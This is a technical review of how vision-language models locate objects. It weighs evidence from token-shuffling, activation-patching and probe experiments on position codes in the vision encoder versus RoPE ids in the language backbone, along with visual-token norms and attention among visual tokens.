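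The next test reversed the order of the tokens within each row, while each token kept its own position ids. This changed 2.3% of all left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.9% in the 7B model. Reversing the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right, changed slightly more (3.7% and 4.4%). The figures for geometry-consistent questions were 2.0% in InternVL3-2B and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B. As long as the encoder's position code is present, these models show no sign of using token order to tell left from right in a single image.

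Answers about above and below were more affected. Reversing the row order changed 17% of them in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 19% in the 7B model. Other rearrangements of the rows also had an effect, so this does not prove that the models infer height from the tokens' positions in the sequence. On geometry-consistent questions, reversal changed 21% of the 7B model's answers, while a cyclic shift and a random shuffle of the rows each changed about 11%. But reversal was not clearly more disruptive than both alternatives in either model.

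The encoder's height code also matters for these questions, but less consistently than its width code does for left and right. Mirroring the height code changed between 50% and 70% of the geometry-consistent answers on CV-Bench, depending on the model, and about 80% on What'sUp. With two options, a rate near 50% could mean the model was guessing.

The backbone may still have some spatial information of its own. When Enhao Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's width code, left-right accuracy fell to chance level, between 48% and 50%, and only 47 geometry-consistent questions remained for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 44 for InternVL3-2B. Mirroring seats and ids together then changed almost 30% of the answers in both models. These changes could reflect a weak signal from the language side that usually makes no difference. But a model near chance gets some questions right by luck, and those answers may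 change under almost any disturbance.

A stored location is also useful only if the backbone can use it to answer questions. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned for spatial questions. Combining its backbone with the original model's encoder recovered the full accuracy gain on CV-Bench's spatial questions, while combining its encoder with the original backbone did worse than the original model. The fine-tuning appears to have improved how the backbone uses the encoder's output, though the two parts may also have adapted to each other.

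### When the encoder sees only part of the image

When a model encodes an image as separate tiles, the position code the encoder gives a token does not indicate which tile the token came from, so the backbone may also need the order of the tiles.

Enhao Cui and colleagues tested this in InternVL3-2B by splitting images into two side-by-side tiles, which lowered left-right accuracy from 73.1% to 66.7%. Swapping the order of the two encoded tiles lowered it further, to 63.0%, and reduced the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.64 on average (95% interval 0.40 to 0.90), which nearly halves the odds. The drop in accuracy is small, but the shift in the odds shows that the backbone uses the order of the tiles.

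InternVL3 normally also receives a thumbnail of the whole image, which gives the encoder a single view of where every object is in the picture. With the thumbnail present, reversing the order of the tile columns and of the tokens within them changed only 2.8% of the geometry-consistent answers. Missing tile identity could contribute to the large chart losses of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. Those models also receive a thumbnail, but it may be too coarse for reading small labels.

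### Location in the background

Kelly Cui's team found that background tokens also carry this information. The probes were trained only on tokens from the squares, but they also assigned positions to the empty background. They usually labeled tokens above and below the left square "left", so the predictions formed vertical strips across the image. The pattern became diagonal when the squares lay on a diagonal.

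Kelly Cui and colleagues then used activation patching to make the location stored in a token's vector conflict with the token's place in the sequence. Suppose an image shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the model has to name the colour to the left of green. A second image swaps red and blue. The team replaced the red square's vectors in the first image, where it was on the left, with its vectors from the second image, where it was on the right, and did the same for the blue square. Each colour kept its places in the sequence, but its vectors now came from the opposite side of the image.

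In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer switched from red to blue. The model used the location stored in the token vectors and ignored the tokens' positions in the sequence, as it would have to do to answer correctly after a shuffle. Of the experiments on stored location, this one comes closest to directly explaining why language models tolerate shuffled visual tokens.

The switch was reliable only when the team exchanged whole strips, including the background, and not when it exchanged the squares' tokens alone. A strip contains many more tokens than a square, so exchanging strips is partly a stronger intervention, but the result shows that the spatial answer does not come only from the object tokens.

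This complicates another result from Li and colleagues. They replaced one object's vectors with the other's in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the average probability of the correct direction fell only from 0.909 to 0.858. They concluded that a single object's vectors contain enough information to determine its relation to the other object. But they left the background in place, and it may have supplied the missing location.

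The encoder stores both absolute position and order among the objects. Kelly Cui and colleagues shifted the row of squares so that the same spot in the image contained the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on both layouts could tell the two cases apart, so the vectors had to contain more than absolute position. A probe trained on only one layout did poorly on the other, which suggests it had relied on absolute position.

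On photographs, strengthening the stored location improved answers. The team added the directions that the probes had learned to every visual token, without telling the model where the objects were. With a single strength for all questions, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on left-right and above-below questions rose from 60% to 77%. The learned directions corrected 43% of its errors, compared with 13% for random directions. The gain was smaller when the team chose the strength on one set of errors and tested it on another. In that test, the learned directions corrected 10 of 31 horizontal errors and 8 of 21 vertical ones, while random directions corrected 5 and 4.

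### A backup in the backbone, and an exception

To test whether the backbone can order objects by itself, Kelly Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's layout information. They replaced each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background vectors with those from an empty image. Accuracy on the squares task fell from 100% to 60% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% for Gemma-3-4B, both still above the chance level of 33%.

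After the encoder's layout information was removed, exchanging only the squares' tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B did switch the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20 of the backbone. The backbone had apparently built its own representation of order in those layers, and further tests showed that this was mostly relative order. Shuffling the tokens would probably disrupt this backup, because their places in the sequence and their position ids were the main remaining clues to the layout. The backup is secondary when the encoder's information is available.

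The encoder's output can enter the backbone at more than one point. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the strips in the projected visual tokens had no effect, but swapping them from the backbone's layer 1 onward switched the answer. In the first case, the unedited encoder features that Qwen3-VL injects into its early layers could have restored the original layout.

Mistral's Pixtral-12B looks like a real exception. Exchanging strips worked only in layers 8 to 17 of its backbone, the same range in which exchanging squares worked after the team removed the encoder's layout. Pixtral therefore seems to build the order of the squares largely in the backbone. It also scored poorly on the task, with 55% accuracy on squares without edits. Removing the encoder's layout lowered its accuracy on squares to 41% but raised it on shapes from 55% to 78%.

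Pixtral's results on photographs fit this account less well. The model answered 90% of the spatial questions correctly, and strengthening the encoder's location directions corrected 27% of its 44 errors, compared with 2% for random directions. The encoder probably contributes more to Pixtral's answers on photographs than the experiments with squares suggest.

### Removing position codes on both sides

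In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources of position by zeroing or shuffling position ids in either the encoder or the language backbone. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp photographs, grouped by correct answer.

| Edit | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 83.5% |
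| Encoder columns set to zero | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.9% | 54.4% |
| Encoder rows set to zero | 46.6% | 78.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| Language-side height and width ids shuffled | 58.3% | 86.4% | 95.1% | 75.7% |

Without the encoder's column information, the model almost never answered "left" or "right" correctly. Without its row information, accuracy fell most for "on" and "under". Shuffling the position ids in the language model did much less harm, and accuracy for "left" improved. After the encoder edits, the model still matched attributes to objects with at least 82% accuracy, down from 91%, so the edits did not simply disable it.

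The language-side ids still had some effect. The same shuffle lowered accuracy from 94% to 83% on a second set of What'sUp photographs, and from 88% to 77% on questions about where a single object is in a photograph. The shuffle also changed the ids of text tokens, so the loss may not come from the image alone.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B depended even more heavily on its encoder. Shuffling the encoder's positions lowered its What'sUp accuracy from 98.7% to 12.3%, while a language-side shuffle left it at 97.7%. On spatial questions about everyday photographs, accuracy fell 14 points with the language-side shuffle and 63 with the encoder shuffle. Zhang and colleagues describe the language-side edit inconsistently, in one place as a change to text ids and in another as a change to visual ids, so the result is weaker evidence about visual tokens than the size of the contrast suggests.

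The balance differed in Mono-InternVL-2B, which processes images largely inside the language model. Its What'sUp accuracy fell from 37% to 22% when they shuffled the visual position code, and to 10% when they shuffled the language-side ids. A model without a full separate encoder may have to rely more on the language model's own positions, but the starting score of 37% is too close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options to support a firm conclusion.

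### Where correct ids matter

The strongest evidence against a purely encoder-based account comes from visual grounding, a task in which a model receives a phrase, such as "the man in the red shirt", and must return the coordinates of a box around the object. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (Chien, Lin et al., 2025) studied how grounding is affected by pruning, which deletes some visual tokens to save computation.

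Deleting just 1% of the visual tokens in MiniGPTv2 lowered its accuracy on RefCOCO, a grounding benchmark, from 87% to 19%, while its accuracy on the general questions in GQA fell by less than one point. The drop on RefCOCO probably came from the order of the remaining tokens rather than the loss of the deleted ones. The pruning method sorts the surviving tokens by importance and then renumbers them, so the model received almost all of its tokens in the wrong order. The model therefore tolerated what was in effect a token shuffle on GQA but not on RefCOCO.

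Chien and colleagues proposed a simple repair in which each token that survives pruning keeps its original position id. The next table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B after pruning half of its tokens by three methods. The model's RefCOCO accuracy with all tokens was 56.1%.

| How they chose the tokens | New ids | Original ids |
|---|---|---|
| By importance | 15.3% | 51.4% |
| At random | 9.3% | 45.0% |
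| At regular intervals | 7.8% | 47.1% |

Selecting tokens at regular intervals, here every second one, preserves their order, so reordering cannot explain the collapse. But giving the selected tokens new consecutive ids shortens each row of the image from 24 steps to 12. If the backbone uses ids to work out coordinates, the mapping it learned no longer matches the grid.

Restoring the ids helped in all five models tested, including Shikra and two newer LLaVA models. Giving LLaVA the wrong ids without deleting any tokens lowered its RefCOCO accuracy but changed its GQA accuracy little. The ids themselves therefore matter, though these experiments do not test the effect of seats separately.

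Chien and colleagues suspected that LLaVA's backbone needs position ids because the encoder loses each token's location by the end. They trained a linear probe to predict each token's exact position id at different layers of the encoder. Its accuracy was 98.4% at layer 1, 61.9% at layer 12, 7.3% at layer 17 and 2.6% at layer 23, the layer that supplies the backbone's visual tokens.

The probe's accuracy of 2.6% is about 15 times the 0.17% expected from guessing among 576 positions. A probe that could narrow every token's position to an area of about 6 by 6 patches, then guessed within it, would score about 2.8%. The result is therefore consistent with every vector encoding coarse location, but also with a few vectors encoding exact location and the rest encoding none, because exact accuracy does not measure how far off the wrong guesses were.

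### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the tasks require different spatial precision. A model can decide whether a cup is left of a plate from their rough order alone, but to draw a bounding box it must place each edge to within a few patches. An encoder that preserves only coarse location could therefore support the comparison but not the box. This explanation fits the contrast between GQA and RefCOCO results in the same models.

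Enhao Cui and colleagues also tested grounding in Qwen2.5-VL, using RefCOCO phrases that contain "left" or "right". After they mirrored the encoder's columns, 57% of the 7B model's boxes overlapped substantially with the box it gave for the flipped image. The figure was 4% both without any edit and after they mirrored the language-side width ids. Location in the encoder's output can therefore guide boxes as well as left-right answers.

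The two models probably differ in how much they rely on position ids. Qwen2.5-VL's width ids change the angle so little that its backbone could hardly learn to read columns from them, so training would have favoured the encoder's code. LLaVA-1.5 numbers its tokens in a single sequence and uses every rotation speed, which makes the ids a usable source of coordinates. Results on Qi and colleagues' 2DS benchmark of synthetic shapes support this, since shuffling sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy even though the questions are about relations and not exact boxes.

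InternVL3-2B also numbers its tokens in a single sequence, but its left-right answers barely changed when the position ids were mirrored, so this numbering does not force a model to use the ids for everything. InternVL3-2B may still need them for grounding, which Enhao Cui and colleagues tested only in Qwen2.5-VL.

The measures also differ, since Kelly Cui's probes classified location into one of three positions, while Chien's predicted the exact patch. With the coarser measure, location hardly faded in other encoders. In the test with shifted layouts, probe accuracy fell from 99.6% at layer 15 to 94.7% at layer 25 in Gemma-3-4B, and stayed above 99% through most of Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder. A three-way probe on LLaVA-1.5's final visual tokens would show whether its encoder loses location or only precision. Mirroring the encoder's position code during grounding would show whether LLaVA-1.5's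 backbone uses the location information that remains.

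## How large visual-token norms may weaken position signals

The location stored by the encoder explains how a model can still place an object after a shuffle, but not why the wrong position ids in the language backbone often do so little harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that the norms (vector lengths) of visual tokens are too large for RoPE to have much effect. In LLaVA-1.5, visual tokens enter the backbone with norms of about 10 to 1,000, compared with about 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. They overlook a normalization step inside the backbone, but the large norms could still matter in a different way.

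### From large tokens to weak position signals

The derivation assumes that a token's query and key grow in proportion to the token. If visual tokens are M times as long as text tokens, their keys are M times as long too. Qi and colleagues put M at roughly 10 to 100. RoPE only rotates vectors, so it leaves their lengths alone. The score between a text query and a visual key then has an upper limit M times as high as the limit for two text tokens:

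s_txt,vis ≤ M ‖q_txt‖ ‖k_txt‖ / √d.

Scores near that limit would give the image almost all the attention, so the model could hardly produce coherent text. Qi and colleagues therefore infer that training pushes the image scores down. They cite earlier measurements in which the image received at most a fifth of the attention in most layers.

The last step concerns rotation. If φ is the angle that position contributes to the scores, the attention weight a_j of visual token j changes with φ at the rate

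∂a_j/∂φ = a_j (∂s_j/∂φ − Σ_k a_k ∂s_k/∂φ).

Because a_j appears as a factor on the right, a visual token with little attention gains or loses little when its position changes.

This derivative is correct, but it applies to any change in the scores, including one caused by content. Suppose two visual tokens each have a weight of 0.10 and the text has the remaining 0.80. If a change of position raises the first visual token's score by 0.5, its weight rises to 0.155 and the other's falls to 0.094, so the first token now receives 62% of the attention to the image. It would also receive 62% if the two visual tokens had started with all the attention, split evenly. Low attention to the image therefore reduces the whole image's influence without making content matter more relative to position.

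The first step has a similar gap. A longer key magnifies the effects of content and position on a score by the same factor, and scaling the scores back down shrinks both. A high upper limit on scores also doesn't show that typical scores are high, since a long key can be nearly perpendicular to the query.

A later version of the study adds three measurements. A Position Sensitivity Index measures how much a model relies on token order, a RoPE sensitivity probe measures how much it depends on rotary embeddings, and a Cross Modality Balance shows how attention heads distribute attention. Qi and colleagues report that visual tokens and the system prompt, the fixed instruction at the start of the input, dominate attention. This finding is hard to reconcile with a derivation in which the image matters little because it receives little attention.

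### Normalization before attention

A more basic objection is that the backbone rescales every token before computing its query and key. Vicuna-7B, like most current language models, does this with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its D components and multiplies each component by a learned gain g:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/D + ε).

The symbol ⊙ stands for component-by-component multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible, then for any positive number c,

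RMSNorm(cx) = RMSNorm(x).

Vicuna-7B has a width of 4,096, so every normalized token has a length of about √4096 = 64 before the gain, whether its original norm was 1 or 50. The gain can make some keys longer than others, but this depends on the token's direction, not its original norm.

The constant ε has a small effect on the shortest text tokens. When ε is 0.00001, a typical value, a text token of norm 0.3 comes out about 17% too short, and one of norm 1 about 2% too short. Both effects are far smaller than the factor of 10 to 100 in the derivation.

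Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Unseen Bias*, pointing out that the vectors RoPE rotates are already normalized. (Bozhou Li leads this group, which is separate from the Li and colleagues cited above.) Because of this normalization, the norm of a visual token cannot inflate its attention scores in the first layer. The derivation by Qi and colleagues does not address the objection, because it assumes that queries and keys scale with the token and includes no normalization step.

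### Large tokens turn slowly

Size can still have an effect in later layers. The backbone normalizes only the copy of a token's state that enters an attention or feed-forward step. It then adds the result to the original, unnormalized state h:

h_next = h + F(Norm(h)).

The length of the update F(Norm(h)) does not depend on the length of h, so the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Only the direction matters to the next layer, which normalizes the state again. For an update of length C at an angle ψ to the state, Bozhou Li and colleagues give the turn θ as

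tan θ = C sin ψ / (‖h‖ + C cos ψ).

A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a token of norm 1 by 45 degrees, but a token of norm 50 by only 1.1 degrees.

Small turns can add up over many layers. Suppose each of Vicuna's 32 layers added an update of length 1, perpendicular to the original token. The token of norm 50 would turn by about 6 degrees if the updates were also perpendicular to one another, and by 33 degrees if they all pointed the same way. The token of norm 1 would turn by 80 and 88 degrees, respectively. Real updates vary in length and direction, so these figures only illustrate the contrast.

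Slow turning could also help a model tolerate shuffling, but this mechanism differs from the one Qi and colleagues propose. In the earlier example of order-dependent updates among tokens A, B, C and D, A made up 39% of the second readout and D 16%. If the four tokens have a length of 50 instead of 1 and the updates stay the same size, A's share becomes about 25.5% and D's about 24.6%, so the readout is almost the same in any order.

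This would protect a model from the change in each token's predecessors, but not from the change in position ids. RoPE rotates the normalized keys by the same angles however large the tokens are, so text tokens can still attend more or less to a visual token because of its new id.

Bozhou Li and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that the difference in speed drives visual and text tokens apart and makes attention to the image less focused. They assume that updates turn tokens in random directions. Each layer then multiplies the expected cosine similarity between a visual and a text token by

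γ = cos θ_vis cos θ_txt.

The paper proves that γ is largest when both tokens turn equally fast, provided the product of tan θ_vis and tan θ_txt stays fixed. But shrinking the visual tokens changes that product. With perpendicular updates of length 1, γ is 0.71 for a visual token of norm 50 and a text token of norm 1. If the visual token shrinks to norm 1, γ falls to 0.50, so the similarity fades faster. The proof therefore does not show that smaller visual tokens would stay closer to the text. The theory also assumes random updates, which is doubtful for a trained model because its attention can move related tokens closer together. The formula for slow turning does not depend on this part of the theory.

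### Sizes and turning rates in trained models

Bozhou Li and colleagues measured visual-token norms in four open models, using 1,000 samples from MMBench, POPE and MMStar. The last column is the visual norm after the projector divided by the text norm.

| Model | Visual norm before projector | Visual norm after projector | Text norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
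| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The large norms come mainly from the vision encoder, a deep network that adds updates to unnormalized states, so its vectors tend to grow from layer to layer. LLaVA-1.5's projector has no normalization layer and increases the norms further. The other three models have one, but their visual tokens still have norms several times as large as those of text tokens, and the gap is wider in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA-1.5.

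Visual-token norms vary widely around their averages. In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation after the projector is 45.6, which is larger than the mean of 40.0. A minority of tokens with very large norms probably raises the average, so many visual tokens may change direction considerably faster than a token of average norm would.

Bozhou Li and colleagues estimated how fast tokens change direction by computing the cosine similarity between each token's states in consecutive layers. A similarity near 1 means that the direction hardly changed. Visual tokens changed direction more slowly than text tokens in all four models. The difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have the largest norm ratios, than in Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. This fits the theory, but the four models differ in many other ways, so the result shows only a correlation. Text tokens may also change direction faster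 because the model must turn each word into a prediction of the next one, while it predicts nothing at the visual positions.

A fifth model, Ovis2.5-9B, did not follow the pattern. It builds its visual tokens from a learned visual vocabulary whose entries have an average norm of 64.0, compared with 1.38 for its text embeddings, yet its visual and text tokens turned at nearly the same rate. Bozhou Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of tokenization avoids the usual effect of large norms. Another possible explanation is that the visual tokens are shorter than the vocabulary entries, because Ovis can blend many entries into one token. For example, an equal blend of 100 mutually perpendicular vectors of length 64 has a length of 6.4.

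### Retraining with smaller visual tokens

Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens rescaled to match the norms of text embeddings. In a second variant, they also added features from the encoder's middle layers. The table gives accuracy on 2DS, their benchmark of synthetic shapes. Its questions identify objects by colour, shape or both, and concern either absolute or relative position.

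| Questions | LLaVA-1.5 | Normalized | Normalized, with mid-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, absolute | 79.6% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Colour, relative | 37.0% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Shape, absolute | 78.6% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Shape, relative | 34.4% | 32.8% | 40.8% |
| Shape and colour, absolute | 70.8% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Shape and colour, relative | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.6% |
| All | 56.63% | 59.30% | 64.80% |

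Normalization alone helped mainly on questions that identify objects only by colour, where accuracy rose by an average of 6.9 points. The other four categories gained an average of 0.55 points, and accuracy on relative shape questions fell. With about 500 questions per category, changes of one or two points could easily be due to chance. If large norms had been hiding position in general, one would expect accuracy on the shape questions to rise as well.

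Mid-layer features account for 5.5 of the 8.2 points gained. They probably give the backbone more precise locations, since Chien and colleagues could decode a token's exact position far more often from the middle of LLaVA's encoder than from its end. This part of the gain is therefore better evidence that the encoder's position information helps than that RoPE was being suppressed. Qi and colleagues suggest that richer encoder features make the backbone less dependent on its own position signals. They did not test mid-layer features without normalization, so the split between the two effects is approximate.

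The gains were smaller on photographs. Normalization raised accuracy by less than 0.6 points on VQAv2 and GQA and left POPE unchanged. CV-Bench 2D improved by 3.3 points with normalization alone and by 2.1 points with the added features.

Bozhou Li and colleagues retrained models of the LLaVA-1.5 design with a normalization layer after the projector. They set the layer's initial gain to T/√D, where T is the average norm of a text embedding. This came to only 0.01 to 0.02 for their two backbones. Such a small gain also shrinks the training signal reaching the projector and the encoder, so in some runs they scaled the signal back up. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

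| Backbone and training | MMStar | OCRBench (reading text in images) | MMLU (text-only exam questions) | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 37.7 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, normalized | 41.2 | 45.6 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, normalized and compensated | 41.2 | 44.1 | 51.6 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 50.3 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normalized | 48.1 | 47.6 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
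| Qwen2.5-7B, normalized and compensated | 50.6 | 49.4 | 71.7 | 69.4 |

The largest gain was 8 points on MMLU, which contains no images. Better use of image positions cannot explain that gain, so visual tokens with smaller norms must improve training in some more general way. The language model may keep more of its original knowledge because it has to change less to accommodate them. The same general benefit could explain some of the improvement on spatial questions in the experiments by Qi and colleagues.

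The retraining supports the link between size and turning, since visual tokens in the normalized model turned at a rate much closer to that of text tokens. But training did not keep the visual and text norms equal. In a run with the Llama backbone, the average gain rose from about 0.02 to 0.04 in the first training stage, which made visual tokens roughly twice as long as text embeddings. Bozhou Li and colleagues also note that visual tokens turned more slowly as training went on, before their speed levelled off, and that some difference in speed may be useful.

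### Conflicting evidence on attention and RoPE

The two studies conflict on how normalization affects attention. According to Bozhou Li and colleagues, large norms should make attention to the image more diffuse, so shrinking the tokens should focus it. Qi and colleagues measured attention over the visual tokens with an entropy score, which is higher when attention is more diffuse. On 2DS, normalization raised the score from 0.76 to 0.90, while adding the mid-layer features lowered it to 0.72. Both variants were more accurate than the original model, which suggests that the spread of attention is a poor indicator of how well a model uses position.

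The attention maps in *The Unseen Bias* also conflict with the idea that large norms suppress RoPE. In the original model, attention from the text gathered near the bottom of the image, even when the relevant content was elsewhere. Bozhou Li and colleagues attribute this to RoPE's tendency to favour nearby tokens, since the bottom rows come last among the visual tokens and so are closest to the question. After normalization, attention moved to the relevant parts of the image. If Li and colleagues are right, RoPE influenced attention more when the visual tokens were large, which is the opposite of what Qi and colleagues predict. However, the maps cover only eight example questions.

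Other work finds that RoPE still has an effect. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) placed identical visual information at different locations in an image and found that current models often gave inconsistent answers. It traces the inconsistency to position embeddings in the language backbone, including RoPE, and not to the vision encoder. Giving all image tokens identical position embeddings made the models more robust to changes of location, without retraining. That would be hard to explain if RoPE had little influence on how text tokens attend to image tokens.

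LLaVA-1.5 needs correct position ids for grounding but barely needs them for general questions. Its visual tokens have similar norms in both tasks, so norms alone cannot explain the difference.

### Testing norms with a shuffle

Comparing how much accuracy the original and normalized models each lose when their tokens are shuffled would test whether large norms caused the original model's tolerance. Higher accuracy with ordered tokens does not show this, because a model can improve without depending more on token order. It may recognize shapes and colours better, receive more precise locations from the encoder, or have a language backbone that trains better.

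Bozhou Li and colleagues did not run a shuffle test. Qi and colleagues come closer in the later version of their study, which reports that their interventions restored sensitivity to position and offers an index of reliance on token order. If the model relied more on order after normalization, that would connect norms to shuffle tolerance, but it would not show that norms had suppressed RoPE, because retraining changes all the backbone's weights and could teach it to use order for other reasons.

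Researchers could isolate the effect of slow turning without retraining by multiplying all the visual tokens of an existing model by the same constant and comparing the drop in accuracy from shuffling at several token sizes. RMSNorm would keep the first layer's attention scores almost unchanged. In later layers, the constant would change only how strongly the updates turn the visual tokens. If smaller tokens made shuffling more harmful, slow turning would be a likely cause of the original tolerance. Very small tokens would be unfamiliar to the model, so researchers would also have to measure the drop in accuracy with ordered tokens at each size.

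## What visual tokens exchange with each other under the causal mask

Inside the language backbone, visual tokens attend to one another as well as to the text. The causal mask makes this attention depend on token order, so shuffling the tokens changes it for almost every patch. Several studies have removed the attention between visual tokens, made it bidirectional or changed the token order. Their results suggest that a model can benefit from this attention without depending much on the order of the tokens.

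### Which patches a token can attend to

In LLaVA-1.5's normal order, a patch can attend to the rows above it but not to the rows below. In a photograph of a dog under an open sky, the dog's patches can attend to the sky's patches, but not the reverse.

After a shuffle, a patch can attend to a random sample of the whole image instead of the rows above it. The patch in position 30 can attend to 29 others from anywhere in the image, and some patches of sky can now attend to the dog.

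The shuffle also changes which neighbours a patch can attend to. In the normal order, a patch that isn't at the edge of the image can attend to four of its eight neighbours, the three above it and the one on its left. After a random shuffle the average is still four, but every number from zero to eight is equally likely. If the position ids change as well, an attention head that has learned to attend one step back to the left-hand neighbour will find an unrelated patch there.

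A random sample of patches is often enough to supply information that many patches share. Suppose a ceiling covers 58 of the 576 patches. After a shuffle, a ceiling patch in position 30 has about three other ceiling patches before it on average, and the chance that it has at least one is more than 95%. The chance is even higher at later positions, which make up about 95% of the total.

### How the exchange refines the image

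Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, tested whether the backbone improves the visual tokens as it processes them. They trained three models with the LLaVA-1.5 procedure, using CLIP as the encoder in one, SigLIP in another and DINOv2 in the third. At each stage they fitted a linear probe that assigned every token to one of the 150 categories in ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. They scored the predicted maps by mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over categories.

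The projector lowered the score in all three models, and the early backbone layers then raised it sharply. With the CLIP encoder, the best backbone layer scored higher than the encoder's output.

Wu and colleagues used an attention knockout to link this recovery to the exchange between patches. They chose images in which the probe mislabelled parts of a ceiling as sky, or made a similar error, and prevented all visual tokens from attending to any token with one of the two labels. Blocking the "sky" tokens corrected the errors in fewer layers, while blocking the "ceiling" tokens left more errors in the middle and late layers. Correctly labelled patches apparently shift mislabelled ones toward the right category.

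This evidence comes from selected images and a comparison of label maps, so it doesn't give an average effect. A probe also cannot show what the model uses in its answers. Still, the experiment suggests why shuffling might do little harm. The patches that helped were those of the right category, and a random sample of patches usually contains some of them. But the knockout blocked near and distant patches together, so it cannot show whether distant ones help as much as near ones.

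### Training without the exchange

A more direct test is to train a model whose visual tokens never attend to one another. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* with two LLaVA-1.5-style models, built on Qwen2.5 backbones with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They removed the attention update at every visual position but kept the feed-forward steps, and text tokens could still attend to the image. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks in four groups.

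| Benchmarks | 3B, normal | 3B, no exchange | 7B, normal | 7B, no exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detail | 39.3 | 24.9 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Text and charts | 27.4 | 10.7 | 31.8 | 27.6 |
| Knowledge | 67.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 69.8 |
| General | 65.9 | 50.2 | 68.5 | 67.0 |

The 3B model lost more than 14 points in three of the four groups. Its 15.7-point loss on general questions is surprising, since the 7B model lost only 1.5. The 3B model may have trained badly without the attention updates, in which case its losses overstate how much the exchange between visual tokens matters. The 7B results look more typical, with the largest losses on visual detail and on text and charts.

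Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SAISA*, made nearly the same intervention but reached the opposite conclusion, that attention among visual tokens is highly redundant. They trained a model with LLaVA-1.5-7B's configuration but computed attention queries only for text tokens, so attention never updated the visual tokens. The model scored slightly higher than the original on all six benchmarks they compared. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.9% on MMBench, from 86.8% to 86.9% on POPE, and from 53.4% to 56.0% on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge.

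*Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models* (2025) also supports that view. The paper reports no loss of performance when each visual token attends only to itself. But its method also changes how text attends to the image, which could offset a loss.

The conflict is smaller than the conclusions suggest. None of Yuan and colleagues' six benchmarks focuses on charts or reading text, where Kim and colleagues found some of their largest losses. On general questions, the two 7B models, which have different backbones and training data, differ by only a few points. A 7B model can apparently learn to answer most general questions without exchange between visual tokens, because the encoder has already combined information from the whole image, but fine print and charts seem to benefit from further processing.

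These experiments also removed the exchange between visual tokens before training, so the models could adapt to its absence. LLaVA-1.5 was trained with the exchange, so its weights may depend on it even if another model can work without it.

### Opening the exchange in both directions

If early patches do worse because they can attend to so little of the image, removing the causal mask between visual tokens should help them. Wu and colleagues retrained their three models with two-way image attention, which lets every visual token attend to every other, and kept the causal mask for text. They used the same data and settings as for the ordinary models and applied the new mask in both training stages.

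With CLIP, the probe's accuracy on the first patch rose by 14.35 points, a relative gain of 23.2%, which implies a rise from about 62% to 76%. The gain shrank over later patches. Peak mIoU rose by only 0.42 points with CLIP and 0.32 with DINOv2, so the mask seems to harm a few early patches and leave most of the image unaffected.

The SigLIP model gained more from two-way attention. With the causal mask, its mIoU peaked at 35.39 in layer 12 and then declined, while with two-way attention it kept rising and reached 41.26 in layer 32. The first few visual tokens' lack of context would hardly account for a gain of nearly 6 points over the whole image.

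Answers improved less consistently than the probe scores:

| Benchmark | CLIP, causal | CLIP, two-way | SigLIP, causal | SigLIP, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.6 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| MMBench | 66.4 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 66.9 |
| POPE | 86.8 | 86.9 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 46.9 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind users) | 56.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

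The DINOv2 model did worse on several benchmarks with two-way attention, including a fall from 51.4 to 45.8 on VizWiz.

Kim and colleagues also let visual tokens attend to each other in both directions, as one of three changes in a design they call LLaViT. The other two are separate query, key and value weights for visual tokens, and features from several encoder layers. Adding two-way attention to models that already had the separate weights raised the text-and-chart average by 1.4 points at both model sizes, from 30.4 to 31.8 and from 32.9 to 34.3. The other benchmark groups gained between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

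The 7B results suggest diminishing returns from connecting visual tokens to each other. On text and charts, one-way exchange scored 4.2 points higher than no exchange, and opening the other half of the connections added 1.4 points. These figures come from slightly different models, so the comparison is approximate.

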